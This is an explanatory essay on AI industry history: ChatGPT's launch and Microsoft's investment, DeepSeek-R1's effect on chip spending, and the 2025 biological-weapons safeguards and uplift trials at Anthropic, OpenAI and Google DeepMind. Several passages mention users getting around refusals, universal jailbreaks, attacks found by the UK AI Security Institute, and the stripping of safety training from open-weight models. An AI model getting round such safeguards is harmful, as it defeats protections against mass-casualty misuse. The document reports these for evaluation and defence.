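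A private demonstration of GPT-4 may have been more important. OpenAI finished training the model, a much stronger successor to GPT-3.5, in August 2022. Bill Gates, who had opposed Microsoft's 2019 investment, wrote in 2023 that he had watched GPT-4 take an advanced school biology test in September 2022. It got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and he called the demonstration one of only two in his life that had struck him as revolutionary. Gates no longer sat on Microsoft's board, so his change of mind doesn't prove that GPT-4 was the deciding factor in the company's new investment. But the demonstration's timing fits the negotiations much better than the timing of ChatGPT's release does.

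ChatGPT changed what Microsoft wanted from OpenAI after the two companies had agreed on the investment. In mid-January Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for the chatbot. Altman said the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity" and was giving users a bad experience. Nadella answered that sooner was best. OpenAI launched a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February. Its 2023 revenue was about $2 billion, twenty times the target that had worried its staff the year before.

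### What other companies did with their money

The combined capital spending of the four largest American technology companies was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022.

| Capital spending | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64bn | $53bn |
| Alphabet | $31bn | $32bn |
| Microsoft | $25bn | $35bn |
| Meta | $32bn | $28bn |
| Total | $152bn | $148bn |

These are rounded figures for calendar years from the companies' own accounts. Only Microsoft increased its spending sharply. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses and delivery after the pandemic, which hid whatever it added for AI. Data centres also take years to plan and build, so a product launched in late 2022 could hardly have led to new ones by 2023. The large increases began in 2024.

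The companies changed what they bought before they changed how much they spent. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, sold $15 billion worth of data-centre products in the financial year ending in January 2023 and $47.5 billion worth the next year. Some of this growth would have happened without ChatGPT. In October 2022, a month before the launch, Meta told investors that AI capacity accounted for substantially all of its planned growth in capital spending for 2023.

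Venture funding shifted in a similar way. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in generative AI, which produces text or images, at $25 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure, while private investment in AI as a whole fell from about $103 billion to $96 billion. Investors had moved money towards companies that resembled OpenAI, and a few very large deals made up much of the increase in generative AI investment.

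Anthropic was one of the main beneficiaries. It had already raised $580 million in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and it raised another $450 million in May 2023. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion that September, and Google up to $2 billion in October. Both companies sell cloud computing, and Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had shown that a stake in an AI lab could bring a cloud provider a huge customer as well as models to offer its other customers. Amazon and Google were probably copying that deal as much as reacting to ChatGPT.

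Meta, which sells no cloud computing, took a different course. In February 2023 it gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, and Mark Zuckerberg set up a new product group for generative AI. Someone leaked the weights online within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for most commercial uses, which cost it little because it had never planned to charge for access to its models. Each of these companies responded to ChatGPT's launch in the way that suited its existing business.

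### OpenAI's own code red

Three years later, OpenAI was responding to Google. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 with strong results in mathematics, coding and interpreting images, and added it to search the same day. In a memo to employees on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and said OpenAI would delay other projects, including its plans for advertising. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively Google and Hassabis had "counterpunched" (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026).

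OpenAI was reacting to Gemini's rapid growth as well as to its test scores. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users by October, before the new model came out, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion, and investors would be less willing to invest if ChatGPT seemed to be losing its lead. Altman had warned staff about "rough vibes" and economic headwinds the week before the memo.

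Altman's code red seems to have changed OpenAI less than Google's had changed Google. In the same memo, he said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must have been developing that model well before the code red. The clearest effect was the delay to other projects, which is easier to reverse than a merger like Google's.

Google's recovery did not last long. In February 2026 Hassabis told Lichtenberg that the company had "really got into our groove". On 5 August he gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's technology chief, took over daily operations and reported directly to Pichai. According to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, Dean left with several colleagues to start a new lab that will run on Google's cloud.

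Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, traced this reorganisation to a difficult year, and no single result from a competitor explains it. Gemini 3.5 Pro had repeatedly missed its release dates. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who had returned to Google to help lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding, where OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead. One of them said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

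If that engineer is right, Google's reaction to ChatGPT contributed to its later trouble by keeping it focused on chatbots while the competition moved elsewhere. But the engineers spoke anonymously during a period of low morale, and Google disputes parts of their account. It denies that power was moving from London to California and says Hassabis now has a larger role in science and long-term strategy. Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. Google said it had begun training the model before the management change, so the new management isn't solely responsible for it.

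### Did the launch start a race?

Critics argue that the launch made AI companies less careful. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". In an interview published in January 2023, Hassabis urged competitors to be more cautious, because AI was on the verge of being able to do serious damage. But that spring he told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

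Google's faster reviews are the best evidence for this view, and Anthropic's conduct supports it too. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its caution had depended on what others released, so OpenAI's launch removed a reason to wait. Partly in response to this dependence, the company's safety policy of that September set thresholds that applied whatever competitors did.

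The AI race may have happened without ChatGPT, but started later. Character.AI had opened a public chatbot in September 2022, Microsoft was preparing the new Bing, and GPT-4 was already trained. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though his reviewer is unconvinced and puts more blame on Altman's and Musk's choices. Without ChatGPT, Google would probably still have faced a serious competitor in search by the spring of 2023, but it would have had less reason to panic because nobody would yet have seen 100 million people start using a chatbot in two months.

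OpenAI's defence is that a lab can't discover how people will misuse a model by studying it in private. Its launch post presented ChatGPT as a step in iterative deployment. Experience with GPT-3 and Codex, a model for writing code, had shaped the new safeguards, and users could now report harmful answers and mistakes in the content filter. Some evidence supports OpenAI's defence. The company had feared that people would use GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse it caught included spam for dubious medical products. ChatGPT's users also found ways around its refusals within days, including many that OpenAI's testers had evidently missed.

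But OpenAI had learned about the medical spam long before ChatGPT, from a paid service whose customers it could vet. The case for a free launch depends on how much more the company learned from millions of anonymous users. They tried a wider range of tricks than paying customers would have, but OpenAI could have had most of that benefit from a release to a hundred thousand people, roughly the number its most optimistic employee expected. Some of OpenAI's own safety staff did not know about the launch, so learning about misuse is unlikely to have been its main aim.

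## DeepSeek-R1, 2025: a cheaper model, and spending that rose

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023 and funded with its own money. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that solved mathematics and coding problems about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. Since ChatGPT's release, investors had backed companies that made or bought huge numbers of AI chips. A week after R1 came out, many of them decided that AI might need far fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply. The big technology companies still spent more on data centres in 2025 than they had planned, and they planned to spend much more in 2026.

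### How R1 learned to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at this, but it published few details and hid the raw working from users. DeepSeek published its method and released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which started from V3, an ordinary language model that DeepSeek had released in December. For each training question the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave a reward r of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. (A second reward, for laying the answer out properly, doesn't change the idea.) Each answer then got a score relative to its group:

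A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the high-scoring answers and less likely to produce the low-scoring ones. If all 16 are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from, so the method only works on a model that already gets some hard questions right.

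R1-Zero was given no examples of good reasoning to imitate during this training, yet its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps, often after writing "wait". But V3 had already been trained on a lot of worked mathematics from the web, including many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the new training was partly bringing out abilities V3 already had.

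R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then added more reinforcement learning and training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
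| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Price per million tokens of output | $2.20 | $60 |

The research group Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and found o1 ahead on six. It thought most of the price gap between the two models came from OpenAI's large profit margin, since DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost.

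### The six-million-dollar figure

News reports often said that DeepSeek had built its model for about $6 million. The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, according to Guo and colleagues, which adds only $294,000 at the same rate.

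DeepSeek's reported figure is plausible, though some people suspected the company of hiding the true one. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training compute to V3's size and data and got about 2.5 million GPU hours. Epoch AI also did its own calculation and found nothing suspicious.

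The figure covers only one training run, and DeepSeek states in its report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800. These are outside estimates, and the dollar totals overstate what R1 cost because High-Flyer shared the chips and used some for trading.

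Many people compared the cost of DeepSeek's single training run with an American lab's whole budget. Comparing single runs gives a smaller but still large gap. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times as many as V3, and used better chips, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges it no better than V3.

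### The crash of 27 January

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* put the loss in market value at $593 billion, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. An index of chip companies fell 9.2%. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an investment firm, said demand for chips, power and large data centres could fall if DeepSeek's model was as good as it seemed.

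The cost figure had been public for a month by then. Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had noticed it in December. DeepSeek didn't launch its free app until January, and by that Monday the app was getting more downloads from Apple's store than ChatGPT. Investors seem to have reacted to the app's popularity as much as to any technical news.

### What the companies spent

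The predicted fall in demand for hardware did not happen. These are the combined figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta:

| Capital spending | Total |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $246bn |
| 2025, as planned in February 2025 | over $320bn |
| 2025, actual | about $410bn |
| 2026, as planned in February 2026 | about $650bn |
| 2026, as planned in October 2026 | up to $740bn |

The first two rows come from The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025), and the $410 billion comes from Tom's Hardware. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives the February 2026 plans. It also gives a lower total for 2025, $359 billion, probably because of how it counts Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June. Both totals are well above the plan. In February 2026, Alphabet planned to spend about $185 billion that year and Amazon $200 billion (Angelo,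 2026). By October, they planned to spend up to $205 billion and about $220 billion, according to Fortune.

The spending plans of early 2025 are weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because the companies had mostly made them before the crash. Microsoft had announced its $80 billion at the start of January. The Milwaukee Independent dates Mark Zuckerberg's statement about Meta's investment to 24 January, the Friday before the crash. Alphabet and Amazon announced budgets of $75 billion and $100 billion in the first week of February, but companies don't draw up budgets that large in ten days. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January it was "too early to really have a strong opinion" on what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure.

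The later increases are more informative. If R1 had convinced the four companies that they were buying too many chips, they could have cut back during the rest of the year, but they added tens of billions of dollars to their spending.

### Why cheaper models might raise spending

Within days, executives were explaining why a cheaper model could increase spending. GeekWire reported that Andy Jassy of Amazon, asked about DeepSeek, said that when a technology gets cheaper, companies build things they couldn't afford before and spend more in total. Sundar Pichai said much the same. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

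The paradox doesn't always hold. If the price falls to a tenth, total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Amodei cited a price cut of roughly that size between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model released 15 months later. Google announced in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about fifty times as many as a year earlier. On those numbers, use grew faster than prices fell. However, Google was giving many of the tokens away in search results, and reasoning models write far more tokens per answer. Most of the growth also came before R1 could have had much effect. Patel and colleagues saw rental prices for Nvidia's chips rising within days of R1's release. That fits Jassy's argument, but a few days of prices are too little evidence to confirm it, and Patel and colleagues considered the paradox overhyped.

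Amodei made a different argument, about training. Suppose $10 million buys a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and $100 million buys one that solves 60%. A method that halves the cost lets a lab get the first model for $5 million. But a lab that planned to spend $100 million will usually still spend it, because the better model it can now get is worth more than the savings. On this view, spending is limited only by how much money the lab has.

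Reinforcement learning and related steps took only about 5% of the chip hours that went into V3 and R1 together. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on the initial training. So at least one lab was using reinforcement learning at a very large scale within six months of R1's release. Other labs were already doing this before R1, though, and training is only part of what the big companies buy chips for.

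Both arguments help explain why the investors' prediction failed. There is much less evidence that DeepSeek made anyone spend more. Spending had already risen 63% in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet were competing for cloud customers who wanted more computing power than they could get, while Meta needed data centres for its own products and advertising. All four also had a reason to tell shareholders that a cheaper rival was good news.

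### Was R1 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that V3's training cost was in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the comparable American models and was, in his view, about a factor of two behind them, so a training cost one-eighth of theirs would be on trend. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $40 million to train, V3 cost about one-seventh as much.

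This depends heavily on the guess of a fourfold gain each year. In 2020, Amodei's team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone, and by that estimate V3 looks well ahead of trend. Amodei also runs a competitor to DeepSeek, but others came to similar conclusions. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs, and Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Google's model beat R1 on the few tests Google published, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed it.

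If R1 was roughly on trend, the shock was mostly about who had made it. Amodei thought so too, because a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected fall in costs. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Kai-Fu Lee had made the same comparison for AlphaGo, but this time the Americans were taken by surprise.

### OpenAI's response

The clearest change at OpenAI was a small one, to how much of its models' reasoning users could see. On 31 January, Sam Altman said in a Reddit Q&A that the company would soon show a more detailed version, and added, "credit to R1 for updating us." OpenAI made the change a week later. It still showed a rewritten version of the reasoning, because rivals can train their models on the original. DeepSeek had just demonstrated this kind of training by using about 800,000 samples, mostly R1's reasoning, to turn much smaller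 models into capable reasoners.

DeepSeek's effect on OpenAI's prices is harder to establish. On the same day, OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost 63% less than its predecessor and was free to try in ChatGPT. It had previewed the model in December, before R1. Three days after R1 came out, Altman promised free access, and he later said he would "pull up some releases", so DeepSeek may have affected the terms and the date. In June OpenAI cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%, which it credited to more efficient software. There is no public record that DeepSeek was the reason for either price, though OpenAI must have found it hard to ignore a competitor charging a small fraction of o1's price.

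In the Reddit session Altman also said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that not everyone there agreed and that changing this wasn't the top priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two reasoning models whose weights anyone could download, its first such language models since GPT-2. Altman told CNBC that month that without them the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, and that this was a factor in the decision but not the only one. By then Alibaba and Moonshot also had strong open models, so the competition he described extended beyond DeepSeek, though DeepSeek had made it famous.

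OpenAI copied only part of DeepSeek's approach and kept its best models closed. Guo and colleagues had acknowledged that anyone could remove the safety training from a public model like R1. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to check that it stayed below the company's High threshold for dangerous capabilities.

### Meta's reorganisation

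Meta had more reason to worry than OpenAI, because DeepSeek had beaten it at its own strategy of giving models away. The Information reported in January that Meta had set up groups of engineers to study how DeepSeek had done it. According to Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg said publicly that he hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances and that the news had strengthened his belief in open models.

Llama 4, which Meta released in April, disappointed developers. R1 can't have influenced it much, because SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 29 January that Meta had already finished training a small version. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg then put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered researchers from rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds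 of millions of dollars.

Zuckerberg's memo announcing the division did not mention DeepSeek. Llama 4's failure is the simpler explanation for the division, and *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) describes Meta as trying to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek probably made the failure more embarrassing, because developers who wanted a free model now had a better one than Llama 4. It did not make Meta more committed to openness for long, and by the end of July Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

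### The argument over chips for China

Since 2022 the United States had limited which AI chips Nvidia could sell to China. Both sides of the debate about those limits cited DeepSeek's models as evidence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3 shows that export controls can't completely stop a country from building models close to the best. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, some of which it had probably bought before they were banned, but the systems he expected in 2026–2027 would need millions, which are much harder to smuggle. DeepSeek's chief executive had said the year before that money had never been the company's problem but the chip bans were, which supported Amodei's case.

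At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, the incoming American commerce secretary, complained that Nvidia's chips were driving DeepSeek's models and said this had to end. In April the government required a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted banned. But officials had been considering that step since the Biden administration, and they justified it to Nvidia by citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers.

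The restriction lasted three months. In July the government told Nvidia it would allow H20 sales again, and in December President Trump said he would let the company sell China the more powerful H200. R1 gave both sides a new example to cite, but it did not move American policy in a consistent direction.

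## Biological-weapons thresholds, 2025: the first safeguards switched on by rule

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. It did so because, after its own tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger level defined in its safety policy. No public event prompted the decision, and outsiders learned of the test results and the safeguards at the same time. OpenAI took a similar step in July and Google DeepMind in August. All three companies worried that a chatbot might help an amateur make a biological weapon, though none had shown that its model could.

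### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2023. It focused on biological weapons, where the worst outcome is a pandemic, and relied on outside partners to assess the other kinds.

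Most of its tests were "rule-out" tests. A model that does badly on one of these lacks some ability that a dangerous model would need, so the company can release it under ordinary safeguards. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. A "rule-in" test, which could show that a model has crossed the threshold, is harder to run because it usually requires watching people attempt a difficult task with the model's help.

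Anthropic came closest to this with an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

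| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors. But an average score of 70% among the people using Opus 4 would have reached the 2.8 limit, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way. It judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The fivefold limit was of little use because the internet-only group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high.

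The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of crossing the threshold, and an inconclusive 0.72 on another. Deloitte's biosecurity staff thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and below the 27 that would have caused alarm. A multiple-choice virology exam could no longer rule out dangerous capability, because the previous model had already passed the experts' average.

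These results did not prompt Anthropic's decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give its next top model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Sonnet 3.7 was safely below the threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready early and expected to need practice.

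The threshold still explains the decision better than anything else. Because of it, Anthropic knew which ability to watch and what it would have to build, and no rival's launch or public scare pressed the company toward the same decision. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, found that Sonnet 4 gave people less help, and left it under the ordinary safeguards. A company that mainly wanted to look careful would have had little reason to treat the two models differently.

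It is less clear whether the policy required the step or only permitted it. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had to apply the higher standard to any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Opus 4 was such a model, so on this reading the policy required the step once the tests were inconclusive. But Anthropic also called the decision proactive and pointed out that the policy let it err on the side of caution.

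### What Anthropic switched on

Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, so a single leaked fact mattered little. Anthropic therefore aimed the new safeguards at "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's defences. Separate language models check each message and each answer as it is written and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also looks for misuse afterwards, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and exempts some vetted organisations from the blocking.

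The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without any of these defences. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls under this standard, which it had narrowed earlier that month. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

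### OpenAI's first High designation

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that the company expected its coming models to reach the High level for biological weapons. OpenAI had already added early versions of the safeguards to o3, which it considered below that level. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted an OpenAI official as saying the company needed "near perfection" in its safeguards.

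Four weeks later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

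The agent was only a little better at biology than o3. It scored no higher than earlier models on a set of virology problems, and below the typical expert on correcting faulty laboratory instructions. Its main advantage was finding and combining scattered information. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could save a trained researcher days of work. They also found errors that could delay a moderately experienced person by months, and thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills.

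OpenAI argued that its previous models were already close to the High level, and that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any one of them looking important. In 2019, by contrast, the company had treated the small difference between two versions of GPT-2 as a reason to release the larger one.

OpenAI's written rule played a smaller part in this designation than Anthropic's did in its own. The framework doesn't specify what the company should do when it cannot rule a threshold out. OpenAI's safety advisers are supposed to weigh all the evidence, and can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. Calling the agent High was a judgement, but once OpenAI had made it, the rule required strong safeguards to be in place before release.

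The safeguards resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast program picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with weapons and may report extreme cases to the police. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks on early versions, and OpenAI patched them all.

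OpenAI also ran a small uplift trial. People with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with the agent's help and one without. The average score on one topic was 50.5% with help and 44.7% without, and on the other it was 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect and found none. But participants used the agent with its safeguards on, so the trial mainly tested whether the safeguards worked and provided little evidence about whether the underlying model had reached the High level.

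Even so, few AI companies had run human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in August 2025, using almost the same wording, and did so again in 2026 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

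### Google DeepMind's alert

On 1 August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, had enough knowledge of some stages of making biological weapons to trigger an early warning. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) placed it at the alert threshold for a Critical Capability Level, which a model reaches when it can significantly help a poorly equipped attacker trying to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind needed more research to tell whether the model had reached the level itself, and in the meantime released it with extra filtering, monitoring and account bans.

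This is the only one of the three cases in which the company later announced an answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) said further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. The two results aren't directly comparable because Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September to focus on expected real-world harm. The company kept the extra safeguards despite these findings.

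Anthropic's example may have made the later decisions easier, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both knew that a competitor had accepted the drawbacks. But OpenAI had been working on its biological safeguards for more than a year, and its April framework already described its models as close to creating serious risks. The three labs were also building models of similar ability and using some of the same tests, which is probably enough to explain why they reached the same position within three months.

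### Acting without proof

Google DeepMind states the standard most plainly in its November report. If the evidence doesn't allow the company to rule out that a model has reached a capability level, it adds safeguards as though the model might have. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same reason for ASL-3 in an interview for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic was not certain that the new Claude was dangerous, but it could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist.

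The argument for this standard is that leaving out needed safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards waste some computing power and inconvenience some biologists, but releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could lead to many deaths, and the company can't take back what the model has already told an attacker. Even a small chance of that outcome can justify fairly burdensome precautions. The most convincing proof of danger would be an attack, so waiting for proof would be especially unwise.

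A company that acts this way never has to demonstrate the danger, so its decision depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. Ho and Berg, two researchers at Epoch AI, responded to the Opus 4 launch by asking whether the labs' tests even measured the risk of an amateur making a weapon. Better tests might have cleared Opus 4, as further analysis cleared Deep Think.

The standard also lets a company decide how much certainty is enough. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic switched on the safeguards anyway. A company in more of a hurry could have used the same numbers to justify leaving them off. The written threshold required Anthropic to consider whether it needed the safeguards, but the decision depended on how cautious its staff chose to be.

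It is hard to see when such a precaution would end. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them, but by the time a company has studied one model thoroughly enough to tell, it is usually selling a more capable one.

### A trial in a real laboratory

All of these tests measured what models knew or what people could write. The best evidence about what people can do at a laboratory bench comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which appeared nine months after the launch of Opus 4. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants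 worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory through 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no instruction in the tasks, which together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

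The laboratory study bears directly on Anthropic's decision because participants could use the Opus 4 series and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers turned off. In Anthropic's own trial, people with access to Opus 4 had scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. That trial graded written plans, which Anthropic had called a much weaker guide to the real world. In the laboratory, the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

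The models may still have helped. People who had them kept cells alive more often (69% against 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance) and succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people with language models than without got through. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

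The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to reveal a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is good evidence against the very large benefit they expected, but weak evidence against a smaller one that could still matter if many people tried.

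Several features of the trial make it a poor guide to the worst case:

- The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and a model might help with that part.
- They excluded people with much laboratory training, the group that OpenAI's experts thought the agent would help most.
- Participants worked alone and could not study between sessions, whereas a determined attacker might have colleagues and many months.
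- They used the models of mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the end. The trial can't clear the much stronger models that followed.

The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial began in late June. The same result might not have changed the decision even if it had come earlier. The top of the range for a typical task, 2.62, is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but so was the score that had worried Anthropic.

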